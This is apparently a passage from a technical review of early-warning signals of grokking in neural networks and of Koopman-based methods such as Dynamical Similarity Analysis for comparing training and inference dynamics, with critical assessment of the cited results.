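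A run counts as "non-grokking" here if it had not grokked by update 6,000. Some runs without weight decay generalised, but only after more than 500,000 updates. A few of the false alarms may therefore have come from networks that would eventually have grokked, although a warning that early would have little practical value.

### Where the detector fails

The same rule raised no alarms on a second set of seeds, which Wang and colleagues had reused from earlier work. It therefore missed all five grokking runs and gave no false alarms on the other 11. Across both sets, it detected four of ten grokking runs and gave false alarms on six of 23 others. The sensitivity of a threshold set at ten times the baseline evidently varies between sets of seeds.

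The height of the residual is also misleading. The runs without weight decay did not grok in time, yet they had the highest average peak, at 0.780 with 500-update windows, compared with 0.676 for a weight decay of 1 and 0.611 for a weight decay of 2. Their recorded outputs also changed the most between recordings, so the peaks may reflect unstable outputs on examples that the network had already memorised.

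The peaks also come too late to give a warning. At a weight decay of 1, the average peak fell at about update 4,370, almost 1,000 updates after the average onset. The order was the same with windows of 250 and 1,000 updates. Any early warning has to come from the first rise in the residual, and whether a rise is large enough to count depends on the baseline and threshold.

The result depends on what one records. In a smaller test on four grokking runs, log-probabilities triggered an alarm in every run, but only two came before onset. The network's raw output scores gave no early alarms. Larger sets of outputs and hidden-unit activations gave no alarms at all, perhaps because the method is designed for one number per example.

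The average peak also depends on the size of the network. At a weight decay of 1, it was 0.24 in a smaller transformer and 0.84 in a larger one. The rule worked on modular multiplication, with a shorter lead, but failed in some other settings, including one where the network trained on half of the addition pairs.

An alarm would be more useful if engineers could use it to decide when to intervene. Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate when the alarm went off, at a random update, or at update 4,000, with ten runs for each strategy. Halving the rate at the alarm prevented grokking in one run and did not reliably speed it up in the rest. The other two strategies did not prevent grokking in any run.

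One failure in ten is weak evidence that the alarm goes off at a dangerous moment. The fixed strategy was also an easy comparison, because update 4,000 came an average of 773 updates after onset, when most of those networks had already grokked. Still, the experiment gives no reason to adjust training automatically when the residual rises.

### Does a high residual mark a fragile period?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training is easy to disturb during high-residual windows. They altered the weights of grokking runs with a weight decay of 1 by small random percentages, during either a high-residual or a low-residual window. They then measured the average gap in accuracy between the altered and unaltered runs over the next 1,000 updates.

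| Size of change to the weights | High-residual windows | Low-residual windows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.107 | 0.034 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.029 | 3.1 |

The gap was about three times as large in high-residual windows for both sizes of change. But each average comes from only four or five runs, and doubling the size of the change did not increase the effect. One network altered in a high-residual window near the transition never recovered. Another network, altered in a low-residual window very early in training, also never recovered, but Wang and colleagues attribute that failure to a separate kind of instability.

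The accuracy gap can be larger even when training is no more fragile. If test accuracy is about to climb from 20% to 100% and a disturbance only delays the climb by 100 updates, the average gap over 1,000 updates is 0.08, close to the value in high-residual windows. The same delay on a flat part of the curve would produce no gap. Measuring how far the weights or output probabilities move apart would help to distinguish greater fragility from a delay on a steep part of the curve.

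The weight norm is the obvious alternative to the residual because weight decay acts on it directly. Across 22 whole runs, the highest weight norm in each run separated grokking from non-grokking runs with an AUROC of 0.98. The highest residual scored only 0.41, which is consistent with its higher peaks in runs without weight decay. This does not contradict the earlier score of 0.933, which came from a different scoring method and a different set of runs.

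Residual and norm compare differently within a run. Wang and colleagues sorted the windows from 21 perturbed runs first by residual and then by norm. At the 1% noise level, the accuracy gap was 3.8 times as large in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones, but only 0.41 times as large in high-norm windows as in low-norm ones.

The second ratio means that low-norm windows were about 2.4 times as sensitive as high-norm ones, so a high norm does not mark the sensitive periods. The norm tends to be low when the residual is high, so sorting by either one selects neighbouring parts of training. The experiment makes it unlikely that the residual simply measures large weights, but a falling norm could still contain much of the same information.

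Wang and colleagues also compared the residual and the norm as alarms, setting each threshold to give a 50% false-alarm rate on the reused seeds. On new seeds, the residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 274 updates, while the norm detected none. A fairer comparison would use an alarm tuned specifically to detect a fall in the norm.

### Other early signals of grokking

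Several other research projects from 2026 look for early signals in the weights or in the network's internal activations.

**Loss-landscape curvature.** In all 12 grokking runs on modular arithmetic, Xu's measure of how much the order of two gradient updates matters began to grow before test accuracy reached 90%, by an average of 1,117 updates. It eventually grew at least 513-fold in those runs, far more than on the two operations that never grokked. But the two groups overlapped early in training, so the difference is clear only in retrospect.

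In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu found the same order of events on two other tasks. The first task is turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the second is tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the first task, the signal came before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and the twelfth had no detectable signal. On the second, it came first in all 15 runs. Increasing the effect made the networks grok about 32% sooner on the first task and 50% sooner on the second, but the same kind of intervention made no difference in modular arithmetic.

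**Update spectra.** A second method compares the directions of recent weight updates. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), Xu takes 20 successive updates, calculates the inner product of every pair, and finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Unlike the Koopman eigenvalues that DMD estimates, these would stay the same if the 20 updates were shuffled.

The gap between the second and third eigenvalues shrank 15- to 110-fold in all 12 grokking runs and shrank comparably in only one of 24 controls. According to Xu's earlier modular-arithmetic paper, the lead time before grokking is about 1,000 updates. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a broader study also by Xu, reports that changes in such gaps came before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and occurred in one of 24 without it.

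This is the cleanest separation among these signals, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. The 12-to-1 comparison measures the total fall in the gap using its value at or after grokking, whereas an alarm would have to be triggered by the first part of the fall, before its full size is known. Most of the controls also lacked weight decay, so the difference in the gap could partly reflect that setting.

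**Representation entropy.** *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the activations of a network's penultimate layer spread across directions. The entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary along only one. In ten transformers, it fell sharply an average of 1,020 updates before grokking.

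Such a fall in entropy is not enough for grokking. In the control, a fully connected network's entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers grokked, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 updates. In a separate experiment, Truong and colleagues mixed each example's activations with a little of another's, which kept the entropy from falling normally. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 updates, or 8,300 when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course.

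They also use entropy to forecast the time left before grokking. Forecasts made just before the transition have an average error of about 4%, but the 95% interval for an individual forecast is about 6,000 updates either way, which is wide when grokking takes about 14,000.

**Class separation.** *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) divides the distance between the average activations of different classes by the spread within each class. In eight runs, this ratio crossed its threshold an average of 950 updates before grokking, while the weight norm crossed its threshold 450 updates after. All eight runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The ratio also needs labelled test examples, so it should have to predict grokking better than the test loss does.

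The leads look similar, but they come from runs of different lengths with different definitions of grokking:

| Signal | Average lead in updates | Typical time to grok | Test accuracy that counts as grokking | Result without grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction residual (Wang and colleagues) | 1,068 (median of 4 detected runs) | 3,400 | 99% | Alarms in 6 of 12 runs |
| Curvature (Xu) | 1,117 | 1,900–3,400 | 90% | Also rises |
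| Update spectrum (Xu) | About 1,000 | 1,900–3,400 | 90% | Comparable fall in 1 of 24 controls |
| Representation entropy (Truong and colleagues) | 1,020 | 14,400 | 99% | Also falls in a fully connected network |
| Class separation (Golwala) | 950 | 5,100 | 95% | Not tested in the eight-run experiment |

A lead of 1,000 updates is about a third of the training before the transition in Wang and colleagues' runs, but only 7% of it in the entropy experiments. The five signals have not all been tested on the same runs, so the table can't show which one is best.

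*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes stricter rules for such a comparison. Researchers would specify the alarm in advance, report its lead time at a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%, and test it on new runs. Those runs would include networks that cannot acquire the ability and networks that could but run out of training time.

Howe's experiments show why it matters both how well a signal ranks runs and how much warning it gives. In small language models learning to copy repeated patterns, two signals ranked the runs equally well by when the ability would appear. One, based on an attention pattern that forms earlier, gave a median warning of 975 updates, while the other, a threshold on the training loss, gave a median of 50.

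On grokking tasks, one of Howe's spectral measurements initially gave a lead of 34,200 updates. It then raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise, and Howe found that it had mainly detected the interventions used to change when networks grok. In one collection of runs on algorithmic tasks, some networks had learned much of the right structure but still could not generalise. Howe found no forecaster that met the 5% limit on that collection.

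## How comparing training differs from comparing computation

The early signals of grokking all track a network from one update to the next. Other researchers apply the same Koopman tools to networks whose parameters no longer change, to follow what happens inside them as they process an input. Both kinds of work describe "network dynamics", so results about training and results about computation are easy to confuse.

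Training time counts parameter updates. Inference time counts the steps, layers or actions of a network with fixed parameters:

| Trajectory | State | One time step | Two systems are equivalent if a change of coordinates turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Parameters and the optimiser's memory | One update | One training run into the other |
| Recurrent activations | Activity of the network's units | One step of the input sequence | One network's activity into the other's |
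| Transformer layers | Internal signal passed between layers | One layer | One network's layer-by-layer processing into the other's |
| Agent's behaviour | State of the environment, such as a cart's position | One action | The motion that one agent produces into the other's |

The parameters are the state during training, and the optimiser and data determine how they change. At inference, the parameters are part of the rule that changes the network's activations.

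The time axis depends on what happens between snapshots, not on which quantity researchers record. Activations form an inference-time trajectory if researchers record them after each word of a sentence, and a training trajectory if they record them on the same sentence after each update.

### Equal training spectra, different functions

Linear regression is simple enough to prove that equivalent training does not imply equivalent computation. Suppose a model with weights w predicts w·x for an input x, and gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, which is their covariance matrix if their mean is zero. Let b be the average of each input multiplied by its target. The gradient is Cw − b, so

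w(t+1) = w(t) − η(Cw(t) − b)

The best weights, w*, satisfy Cw* = b. Subtracting w* from both sides gives

w(t+1) − w* = (I − ηC)(w(t) − w*)

The targets determine where training ends but not how the error shrinks, because the eigenvalues of I − ηC depend only on the inputs and the learning rate.

For example, if the four inputs are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.6. If the target is the sum of the two input numbers, training ends at the weights (1, 1). If it is the first number minus the second, training ends at (1, −1). For the input (1, 2), the first trained model outputs 3 and the second outputs −1.

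Subtracting 2 from the second weight turns any run on the first task into a run on the second, step for step, so the two training processes are conjugate, as their matching eigenvalues indicate. Random targets would give the same eigenvalues.

Conversely, halving the learning rate changes the eigenvalues to 0.95 and 0.8 but leaves w* the same. The two runs learn the same function with different spectra, although rescaling time would remove most of this difference.

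Very wide networks can train almost like linear models, so a similar argument applies to them. In other networks, the targets can affect the spectrum. The earlier network with two weights in a row had a target of 1, and its eigenvalue across the valley was 0.8 at the minimum (1, 1). If the target is 4, the minimum with equal positive weights is (2, 2), where the eigenvalue is 0.2. Training spectra can therefore contain information about the task, but matching spectra do not guarantee that two networks have learned the same thing.

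A recurrent network with a single unit has a simple eigenvalue on each time axis. At each inference step, it multiplies its activity by a weight a. Suppose we train it to predict the next value of a series from the present one, and the true multiplier is c. If the present values have a mean square of 1, the training eigenvalue is 1 − η, while the trained network's inference eigenvalue is c:

| Run | Learning rate | True multiplier | Training eigenvalue | Inference eigenvalue |
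|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Runs A and B train identically apart from a shift in the weight, but B's activity changes sign at every step, unlike A's. Runs A and C train at different speeds but end up as the same network.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

The best-known Koopman method for comparing inference is Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Geometry* (2023) to compare how recurrent networks compute. Earlier measures mostly compared the shapes that the networks' activity traces, but two networks can trace different shapes while following equivalent rules.

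DSA has three stages:

1. Record both networks' activations over time and stack successive recordings into delay vectors.
2. Keep the r strongest directions in each recording, scale them to equal strength, and fit a matrix that advances the result by one time step. This gives an r × r matrix for each network, A₁ and A₂.
3. Search for the orthogonal matrix Q that makes the two fitted matrices as similar as possible.

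An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space without changing lengths or angles. The distance is

d = min over all Q of ‖A₁ − QA₂Q⁻¹‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Q appears twice because A₂ advances a state. Q⁻¹ converts the state into the second network's coordinates, A₂ advances it, and Q converts the result back. The two networks can have different numbers of units, since only r has to match.

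For the trained one-unit networks, the DSA distance is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C. DSA therefore groups A with C, even though A and B have matching training eigenvalues.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. All the solutions have eight stable states, one for each possible memory, arranged like the corners of a cube. A comparison of shapes separated the networks by architecture, but DSA gave distances close to zero, and a classifier using those distances could identify the architecture only slightly better than chance.

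They also tested the opposite case, using three kinds of system that made decisions in different ways, with inputs adjusted to make their average trajectories indistinguishable. DSA separated the systems almost perfectly because it used the noisy individual trajectories instead of the averages.

### What orthogonal alignment misses

DSA is closely related to the eigenvalue distance that Redman and colleagues used for training. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the two coincide in special cases, provided the eigenvalue distance uses squared differences. This happens, for example, when both fitted matrices are symmetric. For other matrices, the two methods can disagree even when the systems are conjugate. Consider

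A₁ = [0.9  0; 0  0.6] and A₂ = [0.9  1; 0  0.6]

Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.6, so the eigenvalue distance between them is zero. An invertible change of coordinates turns one into the other, but it is not orthogonal. The smallest distance that any orthogonal change of coordinates can achieve is about 0.88.

The scaling in DSA's second stage partly protects the comparison from changes of coordinates. If the same linear transformation maps every state in one recording to the corresponding state in the other, and the fit discards no directions, the scaled recordings differ only by an orthogonal matrix, and DSA correctly gives a distance of zero. This protection fails if the networks visit different states or the change of coordinates is nonlinear.

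Godara and colleagues tested DSA under a nonlinear change of variable, using ten versions of the one-variable logistic map. They replaced x with x + θ sin(πx), which is invertible for small θ. The transformed maps are exactly conjugate to the originals, so the distances between versions should stay the same, but the distances DSA computed changed.

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, starts from candidate changes of coordinates between states. For each candidate, it calculates how the observables would transform and checks whether that transformation also converts one fitted operator into the other. The method preserved the distances, but Godara and colleagues had given it a family of candidates that included the correct answer. Nobody knows which family to search when comparing two large neural networks.

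Ostrow and colleagues point out that anyone interested only in conjugacy could allow any invertible matrix in the alignment. The result would no longer be a true distance, so it would be less suitable for clustering networks.

### Telling learning rules apart

Ostrow and colleagues also used DSA to distinguish learning rules. In that case study, they fitted the matrices to quantities recorded from one epoch to the next, so the time axis was training time.

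Ostrow and colleagues' first dataset contained convolutional networks trained with four rules, which were Adam, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Feedback Alignment and Information Alignment. The last two send error signals backwards through separate connections, which some neuroscientists consider more plausible for a brain. They used 21 summary statistics of the weights and activations, and made 50 groups of trajectories for each rule. A linear classifier using the DSA distances identified the rule with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing and about 55% for an earlier linear classifier. Its accuracy averaged 81% over a wide range of DSA settings.

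In the second dataset, small three-layer networks learned by gradient descent, by Hebbian learning (which strengthens connections between units that are active together) or by one of two versions of Feedback Alignment. This time the recordings were activations over 1,000 epochs. Accuracy was 89% once the two versions of Feedback Alignment were treated as one class. That class contained half of the 200 networks, so always guessing it would give 50% accuracy.

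Redman and colleagues distinguish their work from Ostrow and colleagues' by saying that the earlier paper studied activations, not parameters. That is a fair description of most of the paper, but it does not separate change over training from change during a computation. Ostrow and colleagues' learning-rule experiments also follow training, as Redman and colleagues' 2024 experiments do, but with different observables and a different distance.

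These results show that a learning rule can leave a recognisable pattern in a training trajectory, but not that runs with the same rule are conjugate. Differences in speed may also explain part of the separation, since changing only the learning rate changes the fitted matrix. Repeating the classification with several learning rates for each rule would show how much of the pattern comes from the rule itself.

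### A faster version

Comparing many networks with DSA takes a long time. Ostrow and colleagues report that one comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs of their 240 memory networks one after another would take about ten days.

In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) present fastDSA, a method that chooses the number of directions automatically by discarding those too weak to distinguish from random noise. In a test on a three-variable chaotic system hidden in 128 recorded quantities, it correctly kept three directions. It can keep too many when the recording has very little noise, which could matter for training runs that use a fixed batch order.

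fastDSA also speeds up the search for Q. DSA makes Q exactly orthogonal again after every step of the search, while the recommended version of fastDSA lets Q drift slightly from orthogonality and continually pulls it back. In tests on a simulated ring of neurons, fastDSA was about 15 times faster than DSA. The paper's discussion says about 150 times for one of the same tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even the lower figure would reduce ten days of computation to about 16 hours.

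Behrad and colleagues present sensitivity to eigenvectors as an advantage over distances based only on eigenvalues. In their example, fastDSA separates two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which an eigenvalue distance mostly fails to do. As with Germain and colleagues' metric, this sensitivity is a drawback in a test for conjugacy, because the matrices A₁ and A₂ above are conjugate even though they too differ, only in their eigenvectors.

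### Recurrent networks at different stages of training

*Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) used the original DSA to compare recurrent networks during training. The networks learned a compound task made from simpler ones, such as remembering which of two signals was stronger and then choosing the weaker one. Some networks first practised all the simpler tasks, some practised only a few, and some started with the compound task.

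Earlier research found that networks combine the dynamics of simpler tasks when they learn a compound one. More complete practice on the simpler tasks should therefore make a network's dynamics more like those of a network trained freely on the compound task. DSA ranked the networks in the expected order, while two measures based on shape did not.

They then repeated the comparison in six windows covering 10% to 100% of training. Across 3,456 comparisons, pairs with a larger DSA distance tended to have a larger gap in accuracy. The relation was statistically clear but weak. Distance accounted for only 12% of the variation in the accuracy gap, and two networks can perform equally well with different dynamics.

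Each fitted matrix in this study predicts the network's activity one step ahead within a task. The stage of training only identifies which version of the network produced the recording, and none of the matrices predict how the weights will change. The study can therefore show when two networks begin to compute alike, but not whether they came to do so through the same training dynamics.

The results for Mamba, a newer architecture that also processes sequences step by step, show how much comparisons along the two time axes can differ. Mamba learned the compound task 2.7 times faster than the other recurrent networks, but most trained Mamba networks had internal dynamics about as similar to those of the reference networks as untrained ones did. Guilhot and colleagues, who describe this analysis as exploratory, suggest that Mamba learned mainly by changing how its later layers read the internal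 state. If so, DSA on the internal state would miss most of what training changed, while a training trajectory that included the later layers would capture it.

Networks can also learn to compute the same function in different ways. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* describes 90 recurrent networks trained to decide whether three numbers add up to a multiple of 3, a small version of the modular arithmetic used in grokking research. Some networks kept the running total in the timing of an oscillation, while others moved between stable states arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line.

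A map of the DSA distances placed these solutions in different regions. But the networks also had built-in time constants ranging from 20 to 200 milliseconds. These affect how fast activity decays, and therefore the DSA distances, so the arrangements of stable states are better evidence of different computations than the distances alone.

Inputs also affect these networks' activity, so a fit can mix up a network's own dynamics with the effects of its inputs. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* extends DSA to separate the two before comparing networks.

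### Layer-wise spectra that predict divergence

A transformer has no recurrent activity within a single pass, but its layers form a sequence. Each layer reads an internal signal, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Every layer has its own weights, so the rule for updating this signal changes from one layer to the next, unlike the update rule in training. An eigenvalue of 0.9 at one layer therefore doesn't imply that the same component will keep shrinking at the next.

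In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate matrix to each layer of untrained transformers. They passed many inputs through a network once and found the matrix that best converted the signals entering a layer into those leaving it. They measured the share of eigenvalues with a size between 0.9 and 1.05. They reasoned that a layer with many such eigenvalues barely damps disturbances, so noise from aggressive training can persist across the network.

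They used this share to predict which runs would diverge, meaning that the loss exceeded 50 or the gradient norm exceeded 500. The share had an AUROC of 0.995 (95% interval 0.986 to 1.000), while the best measure based on gradients or loss spikes had an AUROC of 0.758 and needed 500 steps of training.

The runs differed in how, or whether, the network normalised its internal signals:

| Normalisation | Runs | Runs that diverged | Average share of eigenvalues near size 1 |
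|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-layer | 25 | 0% | 0.16 |
| Post-layer | 69 | 0% | 0.66 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.16 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Sub-layer | 12 | 0% | 0.13 |
| None | 84 | 96.4% | 0.80 |

All 81 runs that diverged lacked normalisation, but only three of the other 133 runs lacked it. Predicting divergence whenever normalisation is absent would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.989 without calculating any eigenvalues, which is within the interval for the spectral measure. The spectral measure's AUROC shows that the spectra reliably detect missing normalisation, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict which of two similar networks will diverge.

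Measurements taken before training also can't capture the effect of the learning rate. The learning rate doesn't affect a network's first pass over the data, so an untrained network has the same layer spectra whatever rate the engineer chooses. It may train well at one rate and diverge at another. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the highest stable rate for networks without normalisation was 0.002, and two-thirds of the runs at rates between 0.005 and 0.01 diverged.

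An intervention gives stronger evidence that layer spectra matter for training. Kim and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and pushes the share of eigenvalues near 1 towards a target. In networks without normalisation, this reduced the number of diverging runs from 16 of 24 to 3 of 24. Three penalties that were more general and took about the same amount of computation left between 11 and 13 runs diverging. In a transformer with 350 million parameters, the number of diverging runs fell only from 6 of 24 to 3 of 24, which could easily be chance.

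### Layer-wise subspaces that distinguish topics

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied layer-wise analysis to trained language models to find out whether a model processes different topics differently. They used questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they ran 100 questions through a model and fitted one matrix to all the steps from layer to layer. The 50 components that contributed most to the signal formed the subject's "fingerprint".

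They compared fingerprints using the Grassmann distance between subspaces. In a model with 3 billion parameters, 72% of subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same broad category, such as science or the humanities, compared with about 24% by chance. Fingerprints calculated from separate halves of a subject's questions matched about 97% of the time. The results were consistent across seven models from two families.

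The fitted matrices predicted the signal after each layer with an average error of about 18%, but most of this accuracy comes from the similarity between neighbouring layers. Each layer changes the signal only slightly, so predicting no change also does well. On five subjects, that prediction had an error of 24.5%, compared with 19.0% for the fitted matrix.

Fingerprints for law and physics questions may differ even if the layers transform their signals in the same way, because the questions contain different words and their signals may occupy different directions. A useful control would recalculate the subspaces from the same signals with the order of the layers shuffled. If these subspaces distinguished the topics just as well, the fingerprints would mainly describe which signals a topic produces, not how the model processes them.

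The study compares topics within trained models, so it can't show how a model learned to separate them. Repeating the measurement on saved versions of one model would show when the topics became distinct, but not whether two training runs had equivalent dynamics.

### An agent's behaviour across checkpoints

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, recorded the behaviour of agents at successive checkpoints, which are saved versions of a network from different points in training. At each checkpoint, Redman fitted the model

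z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t)

Here z contains the environment's state together with delays, and u is the agent's action. Each time step is one action, and the agent's parameters stay fixed during each recording.

Redman tracked two properties of the fitted model over training. The first is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, which indicates whether motion grows or dies out. The second is the rank of the controllability matrix, [B, AB, A²B, …], which is the number of directions in which actions can move the state.

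One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Redman trained 25 agents with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and recorded 100 trials from every agent at each checkpoint. The A2C agents' reward stayed nearly flat for the first 1,000 epochs, but late in that period their largest eigenvalue fell and their controllability rose. When Redman continued training, the reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

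This suggests that behaviour can improve before the improvement appears in the reward, but it is one example without a false-alarm rate. A fair test would use a rule chosen in advance and include agents that never improve, as Howe recommends for forecasts of other abilities.

How to interpret the largest eigenvalue also depends on the task. When an agent was landing a simulated spacecraft, Redman interpreted a smaller value as greater stability. When the task was to swing a jointed arm above a line, better agents also had smaller values, but Redman described their motion as less stable because success depends on a brief swing. An engineer would need to know what good behaviour looks like in a task before using the eigenvalue to monitor training.

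Fitting A and B is also harder because an agent chooses its actions in response to the state. If it always followed the rule u = Kz, then A + MK and B − M would fit the recording as well as A and B for any matrix M of the right size. We could not then separate the environment's effect from the action's effect using the recording alone. Choosing actions partly at random reduces this problem. But as an agent becomes more consistent, the recording contains less variety, so the fitted A and B may change even though the laws of the environment do not.

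### Using both time axes

An engineer who has changed the optimiser and wants to know how this affected training needs training trajectories. Someone who wants to know whether two recurrent networks carry out a task in the same way needs inference-time recordings. The question of whether a wider network "learned differently" can mean either, and the answers may disagree:

| | Same computation at inference | Different computation at inference |
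|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent training** | The runs may differ only in their coordinates | The tasks or the minima may differ |
| **Different training** | The runs may reach the same result at different speeds | The change affected both |

Inference-time analysis is not always possible. The MNIST networks in the 2024 width comparison have a single hidden layer, so their computation has almost no trajectory to analyse. Comparing their predictions on the same test images would be a simpler way to check whether they learned the same function.

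Comparing both training and computation would be especially useful for studying grokking. During the transition, the training rule seems to change within a window, which makes the fitted training eigenvalues unreliable. Recordings from a checkpoint don't have this problem, because the parameters stay fixed while the network runs. Researchers could use the reconstruction residual to find when training changes quickly, save several checkpoints around that point, and use DSA to test whether the network's computation changes at the same time.

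The usual one-layer transformer is a poor choice for this experiment because it has only one step through the layers. A recurrent network that groks modular addition would provide a longer trajectory. Every checkpoint should process the same inputs, so that a change in the data does not look like a change in the network. Comparison with runs that memorise without generalising would show whether the change in computation is specific to grokking.
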